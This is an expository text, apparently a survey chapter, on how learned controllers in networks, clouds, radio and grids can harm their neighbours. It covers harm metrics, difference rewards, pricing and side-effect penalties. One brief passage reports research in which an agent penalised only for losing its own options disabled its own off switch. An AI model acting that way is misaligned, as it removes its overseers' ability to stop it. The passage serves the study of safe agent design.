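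Astraea's reward includes fairness, and its training ran several copies together. It shared well with copies of itself at the round-trip times it had trained on, 10 to 140 milliseconds, but less well at 160 to 200. A controller trained to share with its own copies can still lose out to a different controller. Astraea's reward also penalises delay, so when Cubic fills a large buffer and delay rises, Astraea sends less and Cubic ends up with almost the whole link.

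Sage's reward includes a measure of how well it shares bandwidth with Cubic, and it did share well in buffers of the sizes used in training. In the small buffer, which was outside that range, a Sage flow competing with several Cubic flows got between 1 and 100 times their average bandwidth.

Orca's share of the link sometimes depended on whether it started before Cubic. With a buffer of one bandwidth-delay product, Orca kept almost all the bandwidth if it started first, but the two ended up with equal shares if Cubic did. Mazilu and colleagues think this is because Orca needs to observe the empty link to measure its capacity and shortest delay.

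BBRv3 also overwhelmed Cubic in small buffers, so this kind of harm does not require learning. The behaviour of learned controllers also depends on their training conditions, which a sender cannot easily check before joining a link.

### How much harm may a newcomer do?

Researchers often use Jain's fairness index to measure how evenly competing flows share a link. The index is 1 when all flows get the same bandwidth. If a new controller gets 90 megabits per second and Cubic gets 10, the index is 0.61. It is also 0.61 if those shares are reversed, though Cubic's users would then have no reason to complain.

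Ware, Mukerjee and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Jain's Fairness Index*, propose measuring harm instead. Let x be a flow's performance alone and y its performance after a competitor joins. For measures where more is better, such as throughput,

harm = (x − y) ÷ x

and for measures where less is better, such as delay, harm = (y − x) ÷ y. If a video call drops from 15 to 10 megabits per second when a flatmate starts a download, the throughput harm is 0.33. If its delay rises from 40 to 50 milliseconds, the delay harm is 0.2.

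Some harm is unavoidable on a shared link, so the criterion has to allow a limited amount. Ware and colleagues argue that a new controller is acceptable if it harms the established one no more than copies of the established one already harm each other. They measure harm in both cases against how the established controller performs when it runs alone.

The 2026 study by Ware and colleagues provides figures for a worked case. One long Cubic flow was using a 25-megabit link when three short flows joined it for ten seconds. The researchers counted the data the long flow delivered over 20 seconds, from the moment the short flows started. Assuming that it fills the link when alone, the harm translates into these amounts:

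| Competitors | Data delivered by the long flow | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.5 MB | – |
| Three short Cubic flows | 46 MB | 0.26 |
| Three short BBRv1 flows | 29 MB | 0.53 |

BBRv1 fails the test here because it caused a harm of 0.53, which is 0.27 more than Cubic does to itself. Equal sharing for ten seconds would have caused a harm of 0.375, so the short Cubic flows, which caused 0.26, took less than an equal share. If the long flow had delivered nothing for ten seconds and then recovered instantly, the harm would have been 0.5, so some of the damage from BBRv1 must have continued after its flows had finished.

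For long flows, the 2026 study subtracts the harm that equal sharing would cause. In the 200-megabit example, Cubic's drop to 4.16 megabits per second is a harm of about 0.98. Equal sharing among three flows would cause a harm of 0.67 to each, so the relative harm is 0.31. By this measure, BBRv3 is clearly less harmful than BBRv1 in some conditions. When one BBR flow joined five Cubic flows on a slow link with a small buffer, the harm was 0.68 with BBRv1 and 0.09 with BBRv3. On fast links with long delays, the two versions did similar harm.

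The 2019 paper discusses three ways to set the limit precisely:

- A newcomer may do as much harm as the old controller does with any workload. This is too lax, because one rare and destructive workload would justify routine damage.
- A newcomer may do only as much harm as the old controller does with the same workload. This is too strict. If large downloads take 75 per cent of a link from short ones today, a better controller for short downloads could never claim more than its present 25 per cent.
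- A newcomer may do as much harm as the established flow would either suffer from that workload under the old controller or inflict on it. The authors prefer this version.

All three versions limit harm to existing users but not to the newcomer, so Astraea would pass in the large buffer even though it gets almost no bandwidth there. The paper leaves open how widely used a controller must be to deserve protection, whether average or worst-case harm should count, and who would enforce the limit.

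### Learning agents that watch other workloads

The harm criterion helps decide whether to deploy a controller, but a running controller also needs a way to detect harm as it occurs. In 2022, Microsoft researchers presented SOL, a framework for learning agents that manage individual cloud servers. Developers write each agent as a model and an actuator. The model collects data, learns and makes predictions. The actuator uses these predictions to make changes on the server, and keeps working if a prediction arrives late.

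Checks on the model reject implausible data and replace the model's predictions with a safe default if those predictions become inaccurate. A check on the actuator measures what happens on the server, and can stop the agent and restore safe settings even if the model appears accurate.

One of the example agents lends customers' idle processor cores to other work. An agent that counted only the cores it lends would have a reason to lend too many, so a safeguard measures how long customers' virtual processors wait for a physical core. If the waits grow too long, the agent gives the cores back. The agent therefore responds to these delays even though its learning objective does not include them. Borrowed cores can also slow customers down through shared caches and memory, but the safeguard misses these delays because they do not appear as time spent waiting for a core.

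### Renegotiating machines by price

Autoscalers also compete for whole machines. Today a tenant usually rents a machine at a fixed price for as long as the tenant likes, or rents it more cheaply as a "spot" machine that the provider can take back at any time. Harith and Kaufmann (2026), in *LaissezCloud*, point out that neither contract reflects how a machine's value changes while a job runs. A training job, for example, loses little if it stops just after saving its progress, but may lose hours of work if it stops just before.

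In LaissezCloud, tenants can bid for a machine that another tenant is using. The current holder pays the highest competing bid, or the provider's minimum price if that is higher, and can set a limit above which it will give up the machine. Suppose a training job sets a limit of $6 an hour for a graphics processor and a chatbot service bids $4. The training job keeps the processor and pays $4. Once it has saved its progress, it lowers its limit to $3, and the processor passes to the chatbot service.

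The $4 is what the machine is worth to the tenant who has to go without it, so the holder pays the cost it imposes on that tenant. No tenant has to reveal how its programs work. The scheme depends on bids that reflect real value, and Harith and Kaufmann leave open whether tenants would have an incentive to bid honestly.

The researchers tested LaissezCloud in simulations based on recorded demand and measured performance. The tenants ran AI models, trained them or analysed genetic data, and rules added to existing planning software set their bids. The table shows how much LaissezCloud reduced the performance lost to competition.

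| Supply of machines | Compared with first come, first served | Compared with spot-style interruption |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17% | 19% |
| Slightly short | 8% | 12% |
| Very short | 23% | 8% |

Prices can create new problems. When a machine becomes free, many tenants may bid for it at once, push up its price and then withdraw. To dampen this herding, LaissezCloud limits how fast prices can change. Tenants switch machines too often if they underestimate the cost of moving, and greatly overestimating or underestimating this cost can reduce performance by up to 30 per cent.

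The researchers gave all tenants comparable budgets, but in a real market a high bid may reflect wealth more than urgency. The price also applies to a whole rented machine, so a tenant pays nothing extra for slowing down another tenant's disk on the same server.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

On 19 and 20 October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in northern Virginia disrupted many online services for more than 14 hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces it to a clash between copies of an automatic program. The program and the systems that failed after it all followed fixed procedures and were not learned controllers.

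DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. Programs find it through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the network addresses of machines. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan that lists the machines to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, apply these plans. They run independently in separate locations so that updates can continue if one location fails.

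The clash took place in four steps:

1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and began to apply it, but ran into unusually long delays.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them everywhere.
3. The first Enactor reached DynamoDB's main entry and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had made its check only at the start, and the result was now out of date.
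4. The second Enactor cleaned up old plans and deleted the one that the first had just applied.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, DynamoDB's main entry was empty, so programs could no longer find the database. The deletion also left the Enactors unable to apply another plan, and engineers had to repair the system by hand. Although the Enactors all had the same goal, acting on an old measurement still caused the failure.

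The engineers restored the DNS entries by 2:25 a.m., but the outage continued. In EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual machines, a management program must regularly renew a record, called a lease, for each physical server. The renewals needed DynamoDB, so leases had been expiring for more than two and a half hours. Existing virtual machines kept running, but EC2 could not start new ones on servers without a lease.

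When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole fleet. There were so many that attempts expired before it could complete them, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. As an invented example, suppose the program can process 100 leases a minute and an attempt expires after ten minutes. With 5,000 attempts waiting, a new one would take 50 minutes to reach the front and would expire long before then, so the program would be fully busy but complete almost no renewals. From 4:14 a.m., engineers limited incoming work and restarted some of the machines running the program, which cleared the queues. The program had re-established all the leases by 5:28.

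The next system, which sends network settings to new virtual machines, then fell so far behind that some of them started without a working connection. Health checks, which test whether machines can handle traffic, failed on these machines until the settings arrived. The checking system repeatedly removed capacity and put it back, which increased its own load and delayed further checks. This led it to take whole locations out of service for some customers, including machines that worked.

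Removing a faulty machine protects users as long as the remaining machines can carry the load. In this case, the automatic response removed capacity that customers needed, and engineers switched it off at 9:36 a.m. so all the healthy machines could return to service. AWS later said it would limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove after failed health checks. It also disabled the DNS Planner and Enactors worldwide until it had fixed the original fault.

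## How can a controller's objective count the costs to its neighbours?

When a controller's objective leaves out a loss, the most direct remedy is to include that loss in its reward. Designers of learned controllers have four main ways to do this.

### Four rewards for one transmitter

In the formulas below, Rᵢ is the performance of controller i, such as a link's data rate, and G is the sum for the whole system. The simplest design gives every controller the same shared reward:

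rᵢ = G = R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ

Somebody has to measure every controller's performance and send the total back to all of them. A weighted sum needs less data, because it covers only nearby controllers:

rᵢ = Rᵢ + w × (sum of Rⱼ over the neighbours j)

CityLight's traffic signals learn from a reward of this kind, with the neighbours' average in place of their sum.

A price for harm charges controller i for whatever its neighbours lose:

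rᵢ = Rᵢ − sum over neighbours k of (Rₖ without i − Rₖ)

Here "Rₖ without i" is what neighbour k would have achieved if i had done nothing. Nobody can measure that directly, so somebody has to calculate or simulate it. The difference reward, which David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed in the 1990s, makes the same comparison for the whole system:

rᵢ = G − (G without i)

The table applies these rewards to link A from the two-transmitter example, while link B is transmitting.

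| A's reward | If A transmits | If A is silent | Gain from transmitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own data rate | 1.415 | 0 | +1.415 |
| Shared reward | 2.830 | 3.459 | −0.629 |
| Weighted sum, w = 0.2 | 1.698 | 0.692 | +1.006 |
| Price for harm | −0.629 | 0 | −0.629 |
| Difference reward | −0.629 | 0 | −0.629 |

With the weighted sum, A still transmits because it counts only a fifth of B's loss of 2.044. A would stop transmitting only if the weight exceeded 0.69. The other three designs count the whole loss, so the change in A's objective from transmitting equals the change in the total.

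The price and the difference reward give the same figure because a silent link earns nothing. They can differ if an inactive controller still achieves something, or if the price leaves out some of the neighbours harmed. A traffic signal, for example, always gives some traffic a green light, so it has no obvious inactive state. *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* describes a variant of the difference reward for such cases that subtracts the average result over all the actions the controller might have taken.

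*An Introduction to Collective Intelligence*, by Wolpert and Tumer, calls a reward "factored" if the whole system benefits whenever the reward rises. The difference reward is factored because its second term does not depend on what controller i does, so any change in i's action changes the reward and the total by the same amount.

*Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (Wolpert and Tumer, 2011) gives a road example of Braess's paradox, in which an extra road makes everyone's journey worse. Two routes connect two towns. Each has a narrow section, where every driver's delay is 10 times the number of cars on it, and a long section, where the delay is 50 plus the number of cars. Six drivers split evenly, and each has a total delay of 83. A new link then lets drivers use both narrow sections and skip both long ones, with a delay on the link of 10 plus the number of cars on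 it. In equilibrium, two drivers take each of the three routes, and everyone's total delay rises to 92.

A driver on the new link would have a cost of 93 on an old route, so a driver who counts only their own cost stays on the link. But using the link adds 153 to the six drivers' total cost, while switching to an old route would add only 125. With a difference reward, both drivers would leave the link one after the other, and each of the six drivers' costs would return to 83.

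Wolpert and Tumer tested rewards based on this principle in simulated data networks. Rule-based routers that always chose the lowest-cost path for their own traffic had costs per packet up to 32 per cent higher than routers that learned from these rewards. The rule-based routers had exact information about current costs, while the learning routers had only estimates.

### How hard is the reward to learn from?

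A shared reward gives each controller the right incentive, but variation elsewhere in the network makes the effect of its own actions hard to detect. Suppose that A and B are two of 100 links, and that each link's rate varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. The total rate then has a standard deviation of 10, while A's choice changes the total by only 0.63. To estimate that effect with a standard error of half its size, A would have to try each action about 2,000 times. If the reward included only A and B, about 40 tries of each action would be enough.

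The difference reward removes most of this noise while still counting every link that A affects, because the rates of the 98 links that A does not affect appear in both terms and cancel. *Adaptive Programming of Unconventional Nano-Architectures* expresses this as the ratio of a reward's response to the controller's own action to its response to everyone else's actions. The shared reward and the difference reward respond equally to the controller's own action, but the difference reward usually responds far less to everyone else's.

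*Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) compared such rewards using a single learning method. Eight simulated crews, bulldozers and aircraft fought a randomly spreading fire. The burn score measures how long the land burned, so lower is better. It was 26.6 per cent with a shared reward, 24.7 per cent with a local reward for treating land in or next to the fire, and 20.9 per cent with a difference reward. The difference reward produced a lower burn score than each of the others in all eight pairs of training runs.

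The local reward worked better than the shared one, even though it sometimes rewarded useless work. A slightly wrong reward can therefore be better than a correct one that is too noisy. But all eight units were fighting the same fire, so their objectives conflicted much less than those of two transmitters on one frequency.

Moghaddasi calculated the difference reward by replaying each step with the same random events but without one unit's work. In an earlier version of the simulator, using different random events for the two replays made the variance 934 times larger. In almost half of the results, firefighting then appeared to have made the fire worse, which the simulator's rules made impossible.

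Operators of real networks cannot replay a moment with one controller missing. They could train a neural network to estimate each controller's contribution, but in this test that scored 27.0 per cent, no better than the shared reward. The four estimators that Moghaddasi examined predicted the team's overall result well but overstated the effect of individual actions by a factor of 9 to 42, so an operator who checked only the overall predictions would have missed the error.

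### When both links react at once

Correct rewards do not guarantee a good outcome. If both links are transmitting, each has a difference reward of −0.63 and would do better to stop. If both stop at once, the frequency is free and each would earn 3.459 by using it, so both transmit again and the cycle repeats. The same cycle can occur under the shared reward, because it gives each link the same best response as the difference reward does.

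Making each link transmit at random barely helps. If each link independently transmits half the time, the average total is 2.44, less than the 2.83 from always transmitting. If all links use the same probability, the best is about 85 per cent, which gives 2.93.

As with the clients choosing between two servers, the problem is solved if the links react one at a time. If A stops transmitting first, B's difference reward rises to 3.459, so B keeps transmitting and A has no reason to start again. The total is then as high as possible, although A gets nothing. The links do not need a schedule for this, because if each reconsiders with a probability of 10 per cent at each step, both do so together in only about one in 19 of the steps when either does.

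Difference rewards can also miss harm that appears only above a threshold. Suppose a grid can safely lose 1,000 megawatts of demand, and 60 data centres of 25 megawatts each disconnect together. If any one of them had stayed connected, the grid would still have lost 1,475 megawatts. Each site's difference reward therefore includes no penalty for exceeding the limit, even though the sites together exceeded it by half. Moghaddasi notes that removing one agent also often changes nothing in tasks that succeed only if several agents act together. An earlier method deals with this by adding imaginary copies of the agent to test what several such agents could achieve.

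### Charging transmitters for interference

Nasir and Guo (2018), in *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Power Allocation in Wireless Networks*, built one of the first learned power controllers to use a price for harm. Each transmitter chooses one of ten power levels every 20 milliseconds. Its reward is

rᵢ = wᵢCᵢ − sum over k of wₖ(Cₖ without i − Cₖ)

where C is a link's data rate per hertz and w is the weight given to that link. The sum covers every receiver where i's signal was more than five times as strong as the noise.

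Such a penalty is easier to calculate for radio, because a formula replaces the replay. Receiver k measures the power that arrives from transmitter i and the total interference. A central training program subtracts the power received from i from the total and calculates the rate k would have without i. It uses the penalty only as a training signal, so no money changes hands. In operation, each transmitter chooses its own power, based on its own measurements and on data from up to five links that interfere with it and five that it interferes with. This data is one time step old.

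The table shows the average rate per link in simulation, in bits per second per hertz. The central optimiser is an established algorithm but is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

| Number of links | Learned, with interference price | Central optimiser with complete, current data | Everyone at full power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 2.78 | 2.66 | 1.37 |
| 50 | 2.28 | 2.17 | 1.02 |
| 100 | 1.92 | 1.90 | 0.89 |

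The last column is a reasonable stand-in for purely local objectives, since more power always raises a link's own rate. The learned controllers roughly doubled its average. However, Nasir and Guo did not train controllers with the same measurements but without the price, so the study does not show how much the price contributed. Controllers trained on a different 19-link network reached 2.50, still well above full power.

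All the transmitters act at the same moment, so they could in principle fall into the cycle of silence and transmission. Their signal conditions differ and keep changing, which probably helps prevent exact ties. A silent transmitter also stores a record of which links it last disturbed, and uses their current data to determine when to resume. A follow-up paper, *Deep Actor-Critic Learning for Distributed Power Control in Wireless Mobile Networks* (Nasir and Guo, 2020), extended the approach to continuous power levels and moving devices.

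Recent work on learned radio control accounts for effects on neighbours in several ways. *Power Control Based on Multi-Agent Deep Q Network for D2D Communication* (2025) aims to maximise the combined capacity of phones and of devices that communicate directly with each other. In *Cooperative MARL-Based Energy-Efficient Power Control for Two-Hop Relaying Networks* (2026), each controller's reward depends on the power levels that all the controllers choose. *Factored Value Functions for Graph-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) models interference as a network of neighbours. It also counts the power that a transmitter uses to send them messages, which Nasir and Guo treat as negligible.

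*Multi-Agent Spectrum Sharing* (2026) instead sets its penalties by hand. It rewards radars for bandwidth and penalises them heavily for interference. The right penalty is hard to choose. In the two-transmitter example, a fixed penalty of 1 would leave both links transmitting. A penalty of 3 would stop both from transmitting even at a cross-gain of 0.1, where both should transmit. A penalty of 2 gives the right result in both cases, but a designer can find it only by working out the losses or by trial and error.

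### How far should the neighbourhood reach?

Counting the costs to every neighbour takes a lot of computing resources. On a square street grid, 5 junctions lie within one step of a given junction (including the junction itself), 13 within two steps and 61 within five. If each junction can be in any of ten conditions, a table covering every combination needs 100,000 entries for 5 junctions and ten trillion for 13.

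Qu, Wierman and Li (2019), in *Scalable Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Networked Systems*, show when a controller can safely ignore distant agents. Take the Q-value of controller i's own reward, keep everything within κ steps of i fixed, and change the states and actions of all the others in any way. The influence of distant agents decays exponentially if the Q-value never changes by more than

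c × ρ^(κ+1)

where c is a constant and ρ is less than 1. A Q-value that leaves out everything beyond κ steps then has an error no larger than this. The training method built on these truncated values ends close to a point where small changes to the controllers bring no further improvement, though a better arrangement may exist elsewhere.

The result requires each agent's next state to depend only on itself and its immediate neighbours, and each controller to act on local information. Under these conditions, if rewards lie between 0 and r, it holds with ρ = γ and c = r/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. An effect needs at least one time step to travel one link through the network, so distant effects arrive late and discounting shrinks them.

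This guarantee can be very weak when γ is close to 1. With γ = 0.5, the value Nasir and Guo use, ignoring everything beyond five steps causes an error of at most 1.6 per cent of the largest possible Q-value. With γ = 0.99, the limit is 94 per cent. Discounting also gives later harm less weight, though the harm itself is no smaller. Qu and his co-authors prove a stronger result for systems in which the effect of the starting conditions fades quickly. If that effect is multiplied by μ at each step, then ρ = γμ, so even γ = 0.99 gives a ρ of about 0.5 when μ is 0.5.

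Qu, Lin and colleagues (2020) show in *Scalable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Average Reward* that without discounting, the decay no longer holds in general, but it does hold if the interactions are weak enough. For each agent, they add up how strongly its own state and action and its neighbours' states can change the probabilities of its next state, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the sum must stay below 1. An ordinary queue fails this condition even without neighbours. A queue of 50 cars and an empty one cannot have the same length a moment later, so the queue's influence on its own next state is already 1. Distant influences may still fade in such a system, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

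Among the four kinds of infrastructure, cellular networks probably come closest to meeting the conditions, because interference weakens quickly with distance. In Nasir and Guo's model, doubling the distance cuts interference to about a fourteenth. Their controllers' lead over the central optimiser still shrank with 100 links, and Nasir and Guo attribute this to the limit of five neighbours in each direction.

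While roads have space, the effect of one junction on others weakens with distance. But when a road fills, its queue can block the junction upstream, and this spillback can spread from junction to junction with little weakening. The traffic example by Qu, Wierman and Li leaves spillback out. When a road is full in their model, the excess cars disappear and the junction upstream keeps releasing more.

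Power grids more clearly fail to meet the conditions, since a loss of demand changes the frequency across the whole grid almost at once. On a cloud platform, thousands of services can be directly connected to one database, so even a one-step neighbourhood may include nearly all of them. An electricity price links batteries in the same way.

Sinha, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *Transformer-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked Systems with Long-Range Interactions*, give cascading power failures as an example of distant effects that the usual methods miss. They propose a test based on whether a small disturbance grows, and try it on a simulated epidemic. At each step, an infected node recovers with probability 0.5 and infects each neighbour with probability 0.1. If every node has d neighbours, the number of infections initially multiplies by 0.5 + 0.1d per step, so the infection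 spreads when d exceeds 5. Across 500 random networks, those with a higher growth factor tended to have more infections, which also spread farther.

A power grid could pass this test and still collapse, because the test covers only small disturbances. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, small changes in load do nothing, but losing one line disconnects the other two. Researchers still build on the decay property, as in *Causality Meets Locality* (2025), so its conditions need checking for each system.

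### Whose costs count, and how much?

All the rewards so far value a unit of data rate equally for every link, so silencing A forever scores as well as taking turns. If the goal is instead to help the worst-off link, and the links cannot take turns, both should transmit. Each then gets 1.415, whereas silencing either link leaves it with nothing. The difference reward depends on the goal the designer chooses as G. If G is the lower of the two rates, the same formula yields a reward of +1.415 for A when it transmits, instead of −0.63.

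Nasir and Guo also test a compromise called proportional fairness, where each link's weight is 1 divided by its recent average rate. Suppose A has averaged 3 and B only 0.5, so their weights are 0.33 and 2. If both transmit, A's reward is 0.33 × 1.415 − 2 × 2.044, or about −3.6, and B's is 2 × 1.415 − 0.33 × 2.044, or about +2.1. A therefore stops transmitting and B continues. As B's average rises and A's falls, the weights shift until A transmits and B stops. Unequal weights can therefore keep the links from reacting the same way at the same time, and also share the frequency more evenly.

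In a simulated network of 19 links, the learned controllers scored 21.25 on the matching measure, the sum of the logarithms of the links' average rates, compared with −14.59 at full power, so the geometric mean of the rates was about 6.6 times as high. The geometric mean drops sharply if even a few links get almost nothing, so this gain reflects much better service for the weakest links.

A designer can also require a minimum signal quality for each link. *Choose Your Battles* (2025) describes the common goal of finding the lowest power at which every link meets its requirement. In the two-transmitter example, if each signal must be as strong as the noise and interference combined, both links can run at a power of 0.2. If each must be twice as strong, no power level is enough, because more power also adds interference, and somebody has to decide which link won't get its minimum.

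Adjusting the weights cannot account for a harm that nobody measures. Nasir and Guo penalise interference only if it exceeds five times the noise. This leaves out little in their networks, because signals there are much stronger than noise. In the two-transmitter example, the interference is exactly five times the noise, so the same rule would not penalise A for causing a loss of 2.044.

The choice of measure can also hide harm. *Power Allocation for Delay Optimization in Device-to-Device Networks* (2025) warns against rewarding a transmitter for a low average delay among delivered packets, because that average leaves out packets still waiting. A transmitter that delivers one packet in 10 milliseconds and leaves 99 in the buffer would score better than one that delivers all 100 with an average delay of 20 milliseconds. The paper's reward counts the waiting packets instead.

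Some harm also occurs too late to be counted in the objective. Wolpert and Tumer note that routers can serve all current traffic as well as possible and still leave the network in a poor state for later traffic. Moghaddasi's difference reward covers only one step, so it gives no credit for the later fire spread that a firebreak prevents.

### Controllers with different owners

A single owner can give every controller any reward it chooses. Nasir and Guo also train one neural network on data from all the transmitters. Competing companies are unlikely to share such data, and none can change another's objective.

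Neighbours may also gain by exaggerating their losses. Suppose A and B belong to different companies and the cross-gain is only 0.1. Both should transmit, since each then gets a rate of 2.585, and A's transmission actually lowers B's rate by 0.874. But if A has agreed to count the losses B reports, B can claim to lose 3, which is more than A gains by transmitting. A then stops transmitting, B's rate rises to 3.459, and the total rate drops by a third.

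Real payments can remove the reason to lie. In the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, a standard scheme in economics, each participant pays what its presence costs the others. Suppose one unit of data rate is worth one euro to either company. If B reports honestly, both links transmit and B pays €0.874 for its interference, which leaves it €1.711. If B exaggerates and silences A, B gains €3.459 but must pay the €3.459 that A would have earned without B, which leaves it nothing. B's profit under honest reporting is exactly its difference reward. The scheme needs someone with the authority to collect the payments, and companies that collude can defeat it. In LaissezCloud, tenants similarly pay what others would have bid for a machine.

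A regulator can also put a price on the harm. *EU-ETS under attack?* (2026) simulates power companies that learn from their own profits under a carbon price. The policymaker in the model has separate goals for emissions and for the cost of the whole system. The companies still pursue profit, but the carbon price makes emissions reduce it.

Prices work poorly when the harm is sudden and depends on how many others act at the same time. A voltage dip of 60 milliseconds is too short for a data centre to look up a price, and a charge for each site's separate effect could leave out the joint harm. A connection rule such as PJM's proposed ride-through requirement avoids both problems because it sets in advance what each site's equipment must do. But it treats sites alike even when compliance costs some of them far more than others. A regulator could let those sites pay others to do more, but only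 if the grid benefits equally wherever the improvement takes place.

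## Do penalties for side effects protect the neighbours?

The rewards in the previous section cover only losses that somebody has thought to include, so none of them would protect the pedestrian beside the puddle. An impact penalty tries to protect such people and things without a list, by charging the controller for changing its surroundings:

reward = task reward − β × deviation from the baseline

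Here β sets the strength of the penalty. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the idea with two robots. One is crossing a room with a vase in its way. Walking around the vase would take only a little longer, so a modest penalty is enough to save it. The other is making an omelette, and its reward for the omelette outweighs the penalty for breaking eggs. The designer has to choose a baseline and a way to measure the deviation from it, but doesn't mention vases or eggs.

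### Measuring what an agent can still do

A simple measure of deviation is whether the agent can get back to the baseline state. But it gives the same penalty for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred, because the agent can undo neither. Krakovna and colleagues' alternative, relative reachability, considers every possible state s:

deviation = average over all s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

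R(x, s) is γ^N, where N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to s. If the agent cannot get there, R(x, s) is 0. In an invented example with γ = 1, an agent that does nothing could still reach all 100 states. The deviation is 0.4 if the agent pushes a box into a corner and can then reach only 60 of them, and 0.05 if it pushes the box aside and can still reach 95.

The future-task method, from *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), adds a bonus instead of a penalty. The bonus is larger the faster the agent could complete a randomly chosen future task in the same environment. On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to interfere with others. In a simulated sushi restaurant, the agent took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it, because some future tasks might require the dish. With such a bonus,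 a network slice's controller might hold on to idle resource blocks so that another slice could not use them.

To prevent this, the method compares the agent with an imaginary copy that has done nothing, and limits the bonus for a future task to what that copy could have received. The agent then left the sushi alone and caused no side effects in three other small grid worlds. A neural-network approximation was less reliable. In a level with three boxes, where the exact method ran out of memory, the approximation caused about one side effect per run, compared with three for an agent without the bonus.

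Attainable utility preservation measures changes in Q-values. In *Conservative Agency* (2019), Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli give the agent a set of n auxiliary rewards, which it does not pursue but must remain equally able to pursue. A later version has the formula

reward = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × sum over i of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)|

where R is the task reward, Qᵢ is the Q-value for auxiliary reward i, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The auxiliary rewards can be random. Breaking equipment makes many different goals harder to achieve, including goals that the designer forgot. In small grid worlds, five random rewards were enough to prevent side effects.

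*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reports the most complex test. The researchers trained agents in SafeLife, a game in which patterns of cells grow and die by simple rules. The agents had to create or remove certain cells, and the researchers counted damage to other patterns as side effects. With a single auxiliary reward, side effects fell to between 28 and 75 per cent of the level without a penalty, depending on the task. In the only task where new cells appeared at random, the agent with the penalty caused 39 per cent as many side effects as the agent without it, and earned 11 per cent more reward. When the researchers made the penalty too strong, the agent stopped moving.

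### A penalty of zero for a loss of 2.044

All three methods measure what the agent itself could later achieve. In the two-transmitter example, link A's current action doesn't affect which powers it can choose at the next step or the data rate each would bring. If the auxiliary rewards depend only on A's own situation, every Q-value is the same after either action. The penalty is then zero, however large λ is, even though link B loses 2.044.

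*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) makes the same general point, that the future-task method and attainable utility preservation protect the agent's own options. These methods can still protect others if the harm leaves a lasting trace that the agent observes. In one of the 2019 grid worlds, the shortest path ran into a walking human, and a collision would have removed him from the grid. The random rewards depended on the state of the whole grid, so removing the human would have changed their values, and the agent walked around him. A full road is also a lasting trace if the traffic signal measures it. Radio interference leaves no lasting trace because it ends when the transmitter stops.

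Measuring the neighbour's options instead of the agent's own only partly solves the problem. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025), Yang, Cakmak and colleagues trained simulated assistants to move boxes in a grid to increase one user's empowerment, a measure of how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. A bystander lost empowerment in 27 to 96 per cent of the grids, depending on the conditions. The researchers point out that measuring reachability can fail to detect such a loss if a state remains possible but no longer depends on what the bystander does.

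However, empowerment would also miss B's loss, because it measures how much control B has and not how much B gets from it. Suppose B transmits half the time. When B transmits, its rate is 3.459 if A is silent and 1.415 if A transmits. When B is silent, its rate is 0. Whether or not A transmits, B's choice fully determines which of two results occurs, so B's empowerment is exactly one bit in both cases.

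### Which auxiliary rewards would help?

The penalty can include B's loss only if the auxiliary rewards depend on what happens to B. The table, which uses λ = 1, shows how much A would have to know.

| Auxiliary rewards | What A has to know | Penalty for transmitting |
|---|---|---|
| Depend only on A's own options | Nothing about B | 0 |
| Random values from 0 to 1 for each of B's possible rates | What B's rate is | About 0.33 on average |
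| B's data rate | What B's rate is, and that B wants it to be high | 2.044 |

With random auxiliary rewards, A would be penalised for changing B's situation, but the penalty would be about the same whether B lost 0.02 or gained 2. It would also be well below A's gain of 1.415, so A would still transmit. With B's own rate as the auxiliary reward, A's total reward for transmitting is −0.629, the same as with the penalty for harm in the previous section. But this requires the designer to specify B's objective, which impact penalties were supposed to make unnecessary.

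When the auxiliary rewards belong to neighbours, the formula also penalises A as much for helping B as for harming it, because it uses absolute differences. Turner and colleagues chose absolute differences in 2019 because an agent penalised only for decreases disabled its own off switch, which increased its ability to pursue other goals. A designer could perhaps keep absolute differences for the agent's own options and penalise only losses for its neighbours.

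The Q-values are also calculated as if the agent would go on to maximise the auxiliary reward. If A's interference has filled B's queue, the calculation treats A as if it would then stay silent until the queue is empty. If A keeps transmitting instead, B loses more than the penalty reflects.

*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) has the agent apply its own rewards to others, so it doesn't need to know the neighbour's reward. This might work for two identical radio links, since A could estimate what rate it would get in B's position. It would fail for an energy-saving application next to a coverage application, because their rewards differ.

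### Rewards that count what others can achieve

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues make the agent's effect on others an explicit part of its reward. In the basic version, the agent acts alone until it finishes its task, and then others act in the world it has left behind. The agent does not know exactly who they are or what they want. It has a set of possible value functions V, each giving the reward that somebody could expect from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. Its reward is

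α₁ × own reward, plus γ × α₂ × F at the last step

where F takes one of these forms:

| Variant | F |
|---|---|
| Expected value | Sum of P(V) × V(final state) |
| Worst case | Lowest V(final state) among the possible value functions |
| Losses only | Sum of P(V) × the lower of V(final state) and V(initial state) |

The researchers call α₁ and α₂ caring coefficients. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores others, and if α₁ is 0, it ignores its own reward.

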